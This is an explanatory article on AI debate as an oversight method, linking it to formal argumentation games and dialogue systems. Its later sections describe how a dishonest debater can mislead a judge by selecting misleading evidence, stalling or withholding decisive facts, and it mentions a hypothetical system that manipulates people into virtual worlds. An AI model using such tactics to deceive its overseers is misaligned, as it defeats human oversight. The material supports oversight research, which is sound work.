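# Formal argumentation games and debate between AI systems as a means of oversight

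## What argumentation games and AI debate are

AI debate is a method for overseeing AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model judges which one won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

Argument games have a longer history in computer science than AI debate does. Since the 1990s, researchers in logic, law and multi-agent systems (the study of programs that interact with one another) have written formal rules under which a player wins by attacking the other side's arguments and defending their own. These games clearly resemble AI debate, but the 2018 paper cites none of that work.

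### The 2018 proposal

The proposal starts from the difficulty of supervising a learning system. On some tasks, such as labelling a picture or picking up a block, a person can show the system what to do, and the system imitates them. On others, people can't perform the task but can tell a good attempt from a bad one, so they compare attempts and the system learns from their preferences. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot with unfamiliar controls doing a backflip.

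For some tasks, a person cannot tell whether an answer is good, because it may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. One could train a second system to point out flaws, but the person may be unable to judge whether an alleged flaw is real, since the objection may itself be flawed, and so may the reply to it. In a debate, the systems keep answering each other until they reach something the person can check. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but if the program plays the rest of the game against a copy of itself, the beginner can count the score at the end.

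The basic game has five rules:

1. Both debaters see the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so each debater tries only to maximise its own chance of winning.

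The debaters learn by self-play, as the best Go and chess programs did. A system debates a copy of itself and adjusts to its wins and losses. Since human judging takes time, a model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most of the debates. After training, the system can state its answer without holding a debate, because the training debates have already shaped what it answers.

All this depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question, to be settled separately for each setting. If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The zero-sum reward matters here because nobody has an independent measure of honesty. If both debaters could be rewarded together for being honest, they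 could agree on a consistent set of falsehoods.

*AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, compared the debaters to expert witnesses in front of a jury. The comparison is loose in two ways. No one assigns the debaters a side, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win, whereas speakers in human debating competitions lose marks for leaving points unanswered. OpenAI also conceded that self-play might not reach optimal play and that people might be poor judges. In 2018 the case for the method consisted of a comparison with complexity classes, one small experiment on images and much informal reasoning about examples.

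In the best known of those examples, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice, one of the debaters, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's feeling of certainty does not end the game, because the judge may be missing a relevant fact. The judge may feel sure of Bali after Bob's first statement, having forgotten about the passport, and then feel sure of Alaska after Alice's reply, never having heard of expedited service.

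Alice and Bob follow a single line of argument rather than covering everything that bears on the choice, such as the beaches, the mild Alaskan summer and the merits of Hawaii. If Alice used her second turn to say "no, Hawaii", she should lose, because she would have left Bob's case that Bali beats Alaska unanswered. The full reason for the right answer is a tree containing every point and counterpoint, which is far too large to show anyone. Irving and colleagues suggest that one path through the tree, if two strong opponents choose it, is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about the opening move.

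### Dung's argumentation frameworks

Most formal work on argument games goes back to Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. The paper aims to formalize an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", by ignoring almost everything about an argument except its conflicts with other arguments.

An argumentation framework is a set of arguments and a relation of attack among them. It forms a graph in which each argument is a point and an arrow from x to y means that x attacks y, or counts against it. (Many writers before Dung, and some since, say "defeat" instead of "attack".) The framework does not record what an argument claims, what its premises are or how plausible it is.

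A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set S defends an argument x if, for every argument that attacks x, some member of S attacks that attacker. A conflict-free set that defends all its own members is admissible, which is Dung's version of a position someone could rationally hold against every attack. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. Every framework has at least one preferred extension, though it may be empty, for example when the framework's only argument attacks itself.

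The grounded extension is more cautious. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. F(∅) contains exactly the arguments that nothing attacks, since these need no defence. Applying F again adds the arguments that these defend. In a finite framework, repeating this step eventually adds nothing new, and the resulting set is the grounded extension. Dung formally defines it as the least fixed point of F, the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. When an attacked argument is accepted because other arguments defeat its attacker, this is called reinstatement.

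The grounded and preferred extensions can differ. Dung illustrates this with a standard puzzle about Richard Nixon. Nixon was a Republican, which is a reason to think he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which is a reason to think he was one. Each argument attacks the other and so defends itself, which gives two preferred extensions, one for each argument. The grounded extension is empty because building it requires an unattacked argument to start from, and there is none. A sceptical reasoner concludes nothing about whether Nixon was a pacifist, while a credulous one may accept either argument but not both.

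### The holiday example as a graph

The last three statements of the holiday debate make a small framework, where a is "go to Bali", b is "your passport will not arrive in time" and c is "expedited service takes two weeks". Statement b attacks a, and c attacks b. The calculation takes three steps.

- F(∅) = {c}. Nothing attacks c. Both a and b have attackers, and the empty set attacks nobody, so it cannot defend them.
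- F({c}) = {a, c}. The only attacker of a is b, and c attacks b, so c defends a. Nothing attacks c, so b has no defender.
- F({a, c}) = {a, c}. Nothing new comes in, and the process stops.

The grounded extension is {a, c}. Bali is reinstated, and the passport objection is out.

The preferred extension is the same set. Of the conflict-free sets, {a} does not defend itself against b, and {b} does not defend itself against c. That leaves ∅, {c} and {a, c} as admissible, and {a, c} is the largest. The grounded and preferred extensions agree because, as Dung proved, a framework with no infinite chain of attacks has only one extension, which is both grounded and preferred. A finite framework has such a chain only if some of its attacks form a cycle, as they do between the two arguments about Nixon.

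Alaska can be added to the graph as d, in one of two ways. Bali sounds better to the judge in the story, so one might let a attack d and not the reverse, which builds the judge's preference into the graph. The grounded extension is still {a, c}, and Alaska is out. This graph also follows the imagined judge's changing opinions. The accepted set is {a} once Bob has spoken for Bali, {b, d} after the passport objection, which brings Alaska back, and {a, c} after the expedited service. But one might equally say that the two destinations exclude each other, and draw arrows both ways between a and d. The grounded extension then shrinks to {c}, and there are two preferred extensions, {a, c} and {c, d}. The passport problem is resolved, but the choice of holiday is still undecided.

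An argument game recasts the calculation as a game between two players. The framework is fixed, a proponent defends one argument, and an opponent attacks it. The proponent puts forward a, the opponent answers with b, the proponent answers with c, and the opponent loses because it has no attack left. Dung describes an exchange "between you and me" in the same way, and notes that a late move can decide whether the first argument stands without attacking or supporting it directly. Here c does this by attacking b, which defends a. The game closely resembles the exchange between Alice and Bob, except that the graph determines who wins, whether or not anyone finds c convincing.

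Xydis, Castagna and colleagues point out in *Applications of Argumentation-based dialogues* that the abstract theory cannot be used to examine how people construct arguments, how conclusions follow from premises or what makes one argument an attack on another. Other formalisms represent the internal structure of arguments and can distinguish, for instance, an attack on a premise ("expedited service does not exist for this passport") from an attack on a conclusion ("Bali is a poor choice anyway").

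### Kinds of dialogue

Argument games need the whole graph before play begins. People who argue rarely have it, because they reveal reasons as they go and each side knows things the other does not. Prakken's *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation* accordingly divides the field into research on inference, which studies what follows from a single, fixed body of information, and research on dialogue, which studies information that is spread among the participants and changes during the exchange.

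The second branch has produced dialogue systems, which are sets of rules for what each speaker may say at each point, what their words commit them to, and who wins. The rules don't cover how to play well. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) illustrates such systems with a dispute about a car. Paul says his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga agrees that it has an airbag but cites newspaper reports of airbags going off without cause. Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then drops the subject and objects that the car's top speed is very high, and Paul takes back his claim that the car is safe. Many of these systems allow Olga to switch objections in this way, whereas Alice would lose her debate by switching to Hawaii.

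Paul's commitments are the positions he has publicly taken, so they change when he makes his claim and again when he withdraws it. Commitments need not match beliefs. In Prakken's example, a defendant may maintain his innocence in court while knowing he is guilty.

Dialogues also differ in purpose. The usual classification comes from Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe's 1995 work, and Xydis and colleagues list five of its types that multi-agent researchers have studied in detail.

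| Kind of dialogue | How it begins | What it is meant to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The parties hold conflicting opinions | Resolve the conflict or clarify the issue |
| Inquiry | Something needs proof | Prove or disprove a hypothesis |
| Deliberation | The parties face a practical choice | Decide on the best available course of action |
| Negotiation | The parties have conflicting interests | Reach a settlement both can live with |
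| Information-seeking | One party lacks information | Pass the information on |

Walton and Krabbe's own list had a sixth kind, the quarrel, which they called eristic dialogue.

AI debate belongs with persuasion dialogues. It usually starts from two conflicting answers, and one side's win is the other's loss. Prakken observes that two-person persuasion dialogues are also zero-sum, and suggests that this may be the main difference between them and inquiry, deliberation and information-seeking. In the holiday example, each debater is trying to win, rather than working out a plan with the other or simply sharing what it knows. This is so even though the question sounds like deliberation and the person who puts it to two well-informed systems is in a sense seeking information.

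In ordinary persuasion, however, one speaker tries to persuade the other. *What Kind of Argument Are We Going to Have Today?* (Cogan, Parsons and McBurney, 2005) models this as a dialogue in which agent A believes a proposition and wants agent B to believe it too. The dialogue succeeds when B accepts the proposition, and the agents may assert only what they have an acceptable argument for. AI debate has neither rule, so Alice does not need to convince Bob, who may privately agree with her from the start, and she may say things she does not believe.

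*Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) includes a closer match in a table of mixed dialogues taken from Walton and Krabbe. The table describes "debate" as persuasion with an element of quarrel, held in front of a third party, in which the speakers hope to persuade both that party and each other. In AI debate, the debaters try to persuade only the third party, a judge who does not argue, and each debater's reward depends only on the judge's verdict.

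Researchers have proved many theorems about argument games and dialogue systems, including Dung's result about frameworks without endless chains of attack. These theorems assume either that the argument graph is already given or that rules determine the winner from what the speakers have said. In AI debate, the debaters write free text and a judge decides who wins, so it is not obvious which of these theorems still apply.

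## The case that argumentation theory already supplies rules for debate

The five rules that Irving and colleagues gave for AI debate do not specify which earlier statement a reply must answer, whether a debater may repeat or retract a statement, or who is losing when a point goes unanswered. The judge has to settle these questions by intuition. Philosophers and computer scientists have written rules for these matters since the 1970s and have proved what a win under those rules means. On this view, anyone designing debates between AI systems should start from those rules instead of inventing new ones.

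Sanjay Modgil states the view most clearly in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, a position paper from about the same time as the 2018 proposal. He wants people and AI systems to work out difficult ethical questions by arguing with each other under formal rules. The person takes part in the argument rather than judging it from outside, but a designer of AI debates would borrow the same argument games, dialogue systems and theorems that Modgil relies on.

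### Winning as a test of justification

All of this work starts from the idea that a claim is justified if someone can defend it against every objection. In the 1950s the philosopher Paul Lorenzen, later joined by his student Kuno Lorenz, used that idea to explain logic. In their dialogical logic, a proponent states a formula and an opponent challenges it. A player who states "A and B" must defend whichever half the challenger picks, while a player who states "A or B" chooses which half to defend. To challenge "if A then B", a player grants A and asks for B. The proponent may assert a simple statement, one with no logical parts, only after the opponent has asserted it. A player with no move left loses.

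One example is the claim "if A then A". The opponent grants A and asks the proponent to defend A. The proponent answers by asserting A, which the opponent has already granted, so the opponent has no move left. The proponent wins without knowing anything about A, as one would expect of a logical truth.

A single win does not show that a formula is valid, however. The formula "A, and if A then A" is not a logical truth, yet the proponent wins if the opponent challenges the second half. A better opponent challenges the first half, and the proponent loses because the opponent has not granted A. Lorenzen and Lorenz therefore count a formula as valid only if the proponent has a winning strategy, a plan that wins whatever the opponent does. The same caution applies to AI debate, where the judge sees one exchange and has to trust that both debaters chose their moves well.

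Dialogical logic tests what follows from a given set of statements, which is not what most disputes are about. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) points out that people who argue ask each other for reasons, so the information they share keeps changing. The philosopher Charles Hamblin began the modern study of such exchanges in 1970. He recorded each speaker's commitments in a commitment store, and a speaker with a duty to be consistent must check each new statement against it. *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation* (McBurney and Parsons, 2009) quotes his description of the store as "a kind of persona of beliefs". Others can hold a speaker to this record without knowing what the speaker believes, which is useful when the speaker is an AI system.

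### The game for the grounded extension

An argument game takes place on a fixed argumentation framework, like the one drawn earlier for the holiday example. Modgil and Caminada, in *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, give these rules for the grounded extension:

1. The proponent opens with the argument in dispute.
2. The players take turns, and each move must attack the other player's last move.
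3. The proponent may not use the same argument twice in one line of play. The opponent may.
4. A player with no permitted move loses that line.

Either player can go back to an earlier point and try a different move, so a game may branch into many lines. The proponent has a winning strategy if it can answer every attack the opponent could make and every line ends with the opponent having no move left. Modgil and Caminada's theorem is that, in a finite framework, the proponent has a winning strategy for an argument exactly when that argument is in the grounded extension.

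The theorem depends on the ban on repetition. The grounded extension grows in steps, starting from the arguments that nothing attacks. If an argument enters at the fifth step, each of its attackers is attacked by an argument that entered at the fourth step or earlier. The proponent can always reply with one of these earlier arguments. The step number falls with every reply, so the proponent never has to repeat itself and eventually reaches an argument that nothing attacks.

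Suppose instead that the argument lies outside the grounded extension. Then it has at least one attacker that no member of the extension attacks, and the opponent plays that attacker. Any reply the proponent finds must also lie outside the extension, so the opponent can respond the same way. The proponent has finitely many arguments and cannot reuse them, so it eventually runs out.

The holiday example shows why winning one line is not enough. In the version of the graph where Bali and Alaska attack each other, the proponent opens with Bali. If the opponent brings up the passport, the proponent mentions the expedited service and wins that line. If the opponent says Alaska, the proponent has no reply, because only Bali attacks Alaska and the proponent has already used it. Bali is therefore outside the grounded extension, as the earlier calculation found.

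### The game for preferred extensions

The game for preferred extensions bans the opponent, rather than the proponent, from repeating arguments. For example, the proponent argues that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the opponent replies that he was not a pacifist, because he was a Republican. In the grounded game, the proponent's only reply is to repeat its argument, which the rules forbid, so it loses. In the preferred game, the proponent can repeat its argument but the opponent cannot, so the proponent wins.

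The proponent would also have won by starting from the Republican argument, and each argument belongs to a preferred extension. In general, the proponent has a winning strategy in this game exactly when its argument belongs to some preferred extension, provided that the arguments it uses across all its lines of play do not attack each other.

The proviso is meant to stop a proponent from winning with arguments that contradict each other. For example, a defence lawyer might answer one accusation by saying that his client was in Paris that evening, and another by saying that the client was in Rome. He can hold out in each line of the dispute by repeating the alibi he has just given whenever the prosecution brings up the other city, but no consistent position contains both alibis. The grounded game needs no such check, because its rules place no restriction on the opponent, and Modgil and Caminada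 prove that the proponent's winning arguments are then free of conflict.

In *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, Caminada says that the preferred game tests whether a reasonable person *can* accept an argument, while the grounded game tests whether a reasonable person *has to*. He compares the preferred game to Socratic questioning, in which the questioner tries to lead someone into contradicting himself. The grounded game is closer to persuasion. In *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, Caminada and Podlaszewski recast the grounded game with an opponent that is as sceptical as possible and concedes a point only when its earlier concessions force it to. An argument is in the grounded extension exactly when the proponent can persuade this opponent. In their version, winning a single dialogue is enough to show that an argument is in the extension, so nobody has to inspect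 a whole strategy. A single won dialogue is also enough in Caminada's version of the preferred game.

Caminada also describes a use close to oversight. A computer system recommends medicine X to a doctor because it is the most effective. The doctor objects that the patient is diabetic and might suffer side effects, and the system replies that recent studies found those side effects to be minor. The doctor could have asked for the full technical justification, but would probably learn more by raising the objections that seem important. If the game matches the underlying theory exactly, the system can defend every conclusion its arguments justify and no others.

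Neither the grounded game nor the preferred game quite fits AI debate, where the judge has to name a winner. When two answers exclude each other and nothing else bears on the choice, both lose the grounded game and both win the preferred one. A designer who borrows either game needs to add a way to break the tie.

### Rules for speakers who build the argument as they go

In a dialogue system, nobody supplies the framework in advance. McBurney and Parsons list what the designer of such a system has to specify: how the dialogue starts and ends, what speakers may say and when, whose turn it is, which statements create commitments, and what happens when commitments conflict. Prakken's 2005 system has five locutions, or permitted kinds of utterance. Each reply responds to one earlier move by the other speaker and either attacks it or surrenders to it.

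| Locution | Replies that attack it | Replies that give way |
|---|---|---|
| Claim ("my car is safe") | Ask why | Concede the claim |
| Why ("why is it safe?") | Give an argument | Retract the claim |
| Argue ("safe, since it has an airbag") | Ask why a premise holds, or give a counterargument | Concede a premise or the conclusion |
| Concede | None | None |
| Retract | None | None |

A claim or a concession adds a statement to the speaker's commitments, an argument adds its premises and conclusion, and a retraction removes a statement. Asking why adds no commitments, but it still counts as an attack because whoever made the claim has the burden of proof. If Paul claims that his car is safe and Olga asks why, Paul is losing until he gives a reason. Once he gives one, the burden of attack passes back to Olga.

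To find out who is ahead, one starts at the ends of the tree of replies and works back to the opening claim. A move that nobody has attacked is "in". A move is "out" if some attack on it is in, and it is in if every attack on it is out. (A move to which the other side has given way also counts as in.)

In the dispute about the car, nobody has answered Paul's reply that newspapers are unreliable, so that reply is in and Olga's newspaper argument is out. Paul's airbag argument is therefore in, Olga's original "why?" is out, and Paul's claim is in, so Paul is winning. Then Olga mentions the car's high top speed. This objection is in, so the airbag argument is out, her "why?" is in again, and Paul's claim is out. A remark three levels down the tree can change the result, and nobody has to form an overall impression of the exchange to work out who is winning.

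Prakken defined a winner at every moment because people seldom argue until one of them runs out of things to say. A stubborn speaker can ask "why?" about each new premise forever, or refuse to give in until the other side gets tired. Thirteen years before the OpenAI paper, he also remarked that one can often trust people to argue sensibly, whereas self-interested software will search through every possible way of avoiding defeat. Its designers may therefore have to write down conventions that people follow without thinking.

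One of Prakken's remedies is a rule of relevance. Under the strict version, every attack must change whether the opening claim is in or out, and the turn passes as soon as it does. This stops a speaker from prolonging the dialogue with attacks that make no difference. But the rule tests only the structure of the exchange, so it would allow Prakken's own example, "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round".

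The formal work also shows that some sensible-looking rules do harm. Prakken finds that if speakers may not contradict their own earlier statements, a speaker can lose a case that the defended statements support. The argument that would win the case may conflict with something the speaker said earlier, and the rules may not let the speaker retract that statement.

In *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, Fan and Toni (2014) built a system in which two speakers put together one joint framework piece by piece. A speaker can contribute a rule of inference, an assumption, or a statement that would count against an assumption, or can pass. Fan and Toni prove that when a dialogue succeeds by their test, its opening claim is acceptable in the joint framework under the grounded extension and two other standards of acceptability. The speakers need not be truthful,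 and Fan and Toni note that one of them might make up rules.

### What a win proves

The central theorem about dialogue systems connects the tree of replies with Dung's theory. Modgil gives it in a general form. Let B be everything the speakers have asserted so far. If they have played "logically perfectly", then for any claim α:

some move that asserts α is in **if and only if** B justifies α.

Here "B justifies α" means that the speakers' assertions together yield a framework in which an argument for α is acceptable. Logically perfect play means that the speakers have made every argument they could construct from B within the rules.

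Prakken proved that, for the grounded extension, the proponent is winning a dialogue exactly when the defended arguments justify the opening claim. The result covers finite dialogues in which nobody concedes or retracts anything, since a speaker can lose a winning position by conceding for no reason. It counts only arguments that their speakers have defended, so if someone asks why a premise holds and gets no reply, the arguments that rest on that premise are excluded. Because a winning proponent's claim is justified by the defended arguments, nobody needs a separate theorem-prover to check the winner. The rules are also fair, in that a proponent whose claim follows from the defended statements does win.

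Without perfect play, a debater can win with a claim that their own statements refute. Suppose Paul claims that a witness was inside a café at noon on Monday. Olga objects that the café is closed on Mondays. Paul replies that it did open that Monday, at six in the evening. Olga's objection is now out and Paul's claim is in. But Paul's reply gives Olga a better objection, since a café that opened at six was not open at noon. If she fails to notice this, Paul's claim stays in.

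Some protocols allow only one reply to each move, which keeps a dialogue short and focused. Under such a protocol, Olga cannot raise her better objection because she has already replied to Paul's claim. Prakken uses an abstract example with this structure to argue that these protocols can be unfair. AI debate also follows a single line of argument, so its designers have to decide whether a debater may go back to an earlier statement when a later one exposes a flaw in it. Argumentation theory gives them a specific reason to allow this.

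The strongest reason to think that the theorem suits AI debate is that debaters trained by self-play might come closer to perfect play than people do. People overlook objections, get tired and concede out of politeness. A debater trained against itself and rewarded only for winning should get better at finding the attacks that the other side's statements allow. The theorem would then help the judge. A program could follow the tree of replies, report which side is ahead, and point to the statement that decides the result. Modgil suggests feedback of this kind for students learning to argue, and cites a working dialogue manager that helps clinicians argue over which patients should receive transplant organs.

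Even so, the theorem's guarantee covers only what the speakers have said, which may be false. Fan and Toni's liar could win a perfectly played dialogue if the other speaker had nothing to say against the made-up rule. McBurney and Parsons also observe that dialogue games, unlike the games economists study, have no payoffs for winning or losing. The theorem describes what follows if speakers make all the right moves, but doesn't explain what would lead them to do so.

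### Arguing with machines about values

Modgil's own proposal is about getting AI systems to act in line with human values. He worries that a powerful system may achieve the goal its operators set in a way they would hate. If told to maximise human happiness, for example, it might reason that happiness depends on brain chemistry and that changes in people's circumstances have little effect on it. It might then manipulate people into living more and more of their lives in virtual worlds, for their own benefit.

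One common response is to have the system learn values by watching people and asking them questions. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system treats people's actions as evidence of what they want. Modgil objects that people do not always behave ethically, so their actions are a poor guide. People are also often unsure what is right, especially when a technology is new and there is no precedent, so there may be no settled human answer for the system to learn.

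When people face a question like this, they argue about it. Modgil's example is the committee that the British government set up under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider fertility treatment and research on human embryos. Its work led to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990. Modgil proposes that people and AI systems hold similar discussions, which he calls "value deliberation" dialogues to distinguish them from value learning. The AI system would contribute its much greater access to information and its ability to look further ahead, and people would contribute their concerns and values. Over many such dialogues, he suggests, AI systems might gradually acquire human values, much as people absorb the norms of their society.

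Such dialogues need a way to argue about preferences, and Dung's original theory has none. Modgil's earlier work adds one by letting an argument attack an attack. In the holiday example, Bali and Alaska attack each other and neither wins. If someone now argues that the traveller cares more about warmth than scenery, that argument attacks Alaska's attack on Bali. With that attack defeated, Bali is back in the grounded extension. The earlier version of this example built the judge's preference into the graph by leaving out the arrow from Alaska to Bali. Here the preference is itself an argument, so the other side can dispute it. Someone might reply that the traveller has always chosen scenery over warmth, and the two sides would then have to argue about which preference should count.

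Allowing debaters to argue about preferences and values is attractive for AI debate because it offers a way to break ties and lets them discuss the judge's values openly. These are the dialogues Modgil most wanted to hold, but their mathematics is the least complete. He reports that the correspondence between winning and being justified, the theorem that best supports his general approach, was still only a conjecture for them.

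### The shared interest in the truth

Modgil cites the cognitive psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber to show that dialogue improves reasoning. On their account, people evolved the ability to reason so that they could exchange arguments, not so that they could think better alone. A listener who believes everything is easy to mislead, so listeners benefit from asking for reasons and looking for objections. A speaker is more likely to convince a vigilant listener by giving reasons. As a result, people can share more and better information than they could if they had to rely on trust.

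People who reason alone tend to look for support for what they already think and overlook what counts against it. Mercier and Sperber regard this confirmation bias as normal because they think reasoning evolved for making one's case. The bias does less damage in a discussion, where each person looks for flaws in the others' arguments. Modgil draws on evidence, reviewed by Mercier and Sperber, that people reason better together than alone.

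He says, however, that this benefit depends on the speakers sharing an interest in finding the truth or making the right decision. His main applications, in classrooms, hospitals, public consultation and conversation between people and machines, all assume this shared interest.

AI debate does not require the goodwill that Modgil's dialogues rely on. Irving and colleagues reward each debater only for beating the other, and hope that rivalry can take the place of goodwill. Part of Mercier and Sperber's account fits this arrangement fairly well, since debaters who argue one-sidedly before a critical judge resemble speakers who face a vigilant listener. But a speaker in an ordinary discussion can gain by admitting that the other person is right, whereas a debater who does so loses.

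The formal results can still hold after this change. Prakken already treats persuasion between two people as zero-sum, and the correspondence theorem applies to what speakers assert, whatever their motives. The psychological evidence, however, is about groups whose members want the right answer. Someone who applies Modgil's rules to AI debate can therefore keep the theorems, but needs separate evidence that a contest between rivals leads a judge to better conclusions.

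## The case that argumentation frameworks matter little for AI debate

A claim that wins a debate under formal rules has survived every objection raised against it, but it may still be false. Someone who uses debate to oversee an AI system needs to know whether the claim is true. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of AI debate around that question. They mentioned the large, older literature on argumentation frameworks only briefly, writing that it "seems less relevant" to their purpose.

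They gave two reasons. That literature is about non-monotonic reasoning, which they describe as reasoning that allows claims to be retracted. It also takes the language of the debate and the structure of the arguments as given, whereas they wanted to study how arguments relate to an underlying model of the world.

They found the language of Prakken's 2006 review of persuasion dialogues particularly suitable, so they did not reject the whole field. Prakken describes a dialogue system by its communication language, its protocol, its outcome rules and its effect rules, which determine how each move changes the speakers' commitments. He also separates dialogues that end when one speaker accepts the other's view from dialogues in which a third party can decide the result. A judge in AI debate can rule against a debater who never concedes, just as a court can convict a suspect who maintains his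 innocence throughout.

A remark in *Argumentation Without Arguments* (2010) suggests a reason to model AI debate with dialogue systems rather than frameworks. The proponent and opponent in an argument game are "just metaphors" for the form of a computation, while dialogue systems are meant for conflicts between genuine agents. AI debaters are agents in this sense, since each pursues a reward and chooses what to say.

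### The debate game

Kovařík and Carey's model begins with a set of possible worlds and a prior, which gives each world a probability before the debate starts. It also includes a measure of how far any answer deviates from the truth in a given world. If the question is which restaurant to visit, the deviation might be how dissatisfied the person would be there. The judge can learn something about the world through experiments, such as comparing two menus, which take little effort but may be unreliable.

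A debate game then goes as follows:

1. Chance picks a world according to the prior. Both debaters see the world and the question.
2. The debaters choose their answers at the same time.
3. They take turns making arguments that the protocol allows, until the debate ends.
4. The judge carries out one experiment.
5. The judge rewards the debaters on the basis of the exchange and the experiment, and one debater's gain is the other's loss.
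6. The answer of the debater with the higher reward becomes the outcome. A random draw settles ties.

The error of the debate is how far this outcome deviates from the truth. A debate is truth-promoting if the error is zero in every world the prior allows, whichever optimal strategies the debaters use. It is ε-truth-promoting if the error never exceeds ε.

Kovařík and Carey use a communication language, a protocol and a rule for deciding the winner, all of which have counterparts in Prakken's review. They add worlds, a prior and a measure of deviation, which the review lacks. These additions let them ask whether the winner is right, a question nobody can ask of a bare argumentation framework.

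In the model, once both debaters have given their answers, the rest of the debate is a zero-sum game in which each player sees every move, as in chess, so it has a fixed value under optimal play. Each debater can therefore work out in advance how well each possible answer would fare against the opponent's and choose the one that is easiest to defend. The designer has to ensure that this is the true answer.

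### The image experiment of 2018

To get results, Kovařík and Carey studied a very simple kind of debate, based on the one experiment in the original proposal. In that experiment, Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Only the debaters saw the image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. They could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose pixels that gave a misleading impression.

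The judge was a neural network that Irving and colleagues had already trained to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels, all from the digit itself and not the black background. The debaters were search programs that explored many possible continuations before each move and could query the judge as they did so. In one version, the liar had to name a false digit before the first move. In the other, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, so it could switch to a different false digit during the game.

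| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy after debate, lie not fixed | Accuracy after debate, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped the judge in every case, and it helped much more when the liar had to commit to one lie. The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the ban on revealing background pixels. An honest debater would want to show that a 5 is not an 8 by pointing to the gap where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules did not allow it.

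### Feature debate

Feature debate replaces the image with an endless list of facts about the world, called features, each of which has a value between 0 and 1. The question is what value some function f of these features takes. Every argument has the form "feature i has the value x", and nobody may reveal the same feature twice. Each debater makes N arguments, so the judge hears 2N.

The judge knows the prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. At the end, the judge's belief, written f̂, is the average value of f over the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by their probabilities. If the debaters' answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater's reward is

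u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the second debater's reward is the negative of this. A debater does well when its own answer is close to the judge's final belief and its opponent's answer is far away.

The debater with the higher answer therefore tries to push the judge's belief up, and the other tries to push it down. Under optimal play, the judge's final belief can depend on who speaks last, ending lower if the debater pushing down has the last turn and higher if the debater pushing up has it. Kovařík and Carey prove that, when chance decides who goes first, the optimal answers are exactly those from the lower final belief to the higher one, so a debater does worse by giving a true answer outside that range.

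Feature debate is truth-promoting if f depends on at most N features. An honest debater has N turns, which is enough to reveal every relevant feature. The judge then knows the true value of f whatever the opponent does, so the upper and lower beliefs both equal that value.

This guarantee no longer holds once the question depends on N + 1 features. Suppose N = 2 and the question asks for the exclusive-or of three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. All combinations are equally likely, and all three bits are in fact 1, so the correct answer is 1.

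- Before the debate, four of the eight combinations have an odd number of ones, so the judge's belief is ½.
- When the honest debater reveals the first bit, four combinations remain and two of them are odd. The belief is still ½.
- When the honest debater reveals the second bit, two combinations remain and one of them is odd. The belief is still ½.

The honest debater has run out of turns and the opponent has spent both of its turns on irrelevant features, so the judge never sees the third bit. If the honest debater answered 1 and the opponent answered ½, the honest debater's reward is |½ − ½| − |½ − 1| = −½. The only optimal answer is ½, which is wrong by ½ in every possible world. Four turns were enough to reveal all three bits, but one debater gains by keeping the judge from seeing them all.

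The error can even reach 1, the largest possible. Suppose each feature is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the question is whether N + 1 of them all equal exactly 1. Until the judge has seen all N + 1, the probability that they all equal 1 is zero. In the rare world where they do, the opponent again wastes its turns, and the judge ends up certain of the wrong answer.

### Unfair questions and stalling

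Kovařík and Carey call a question unfair when one side needs a much longer argument than the other. One example is whether all the smoke alarms in a building work. A debater can prove that an alarm is broken by pointing to it, but if they all work, the honest debater has to go through them one at a time while the opponent talks about something else.

A dishonest debater can also stall. In Kovařík and Carey's construction, a question contains an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. At first the two cancel out and do not affect the judge's belief. Then the dishonest debater reveals that the problem exists, the belief drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. The passport objection in the holiday example works this way, since Bob needs one turn to bring up the expedited service. If a question contains many such problems, or each takes several turns to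 explain away, the judge's patience runs out before the honest debater gets to the point.

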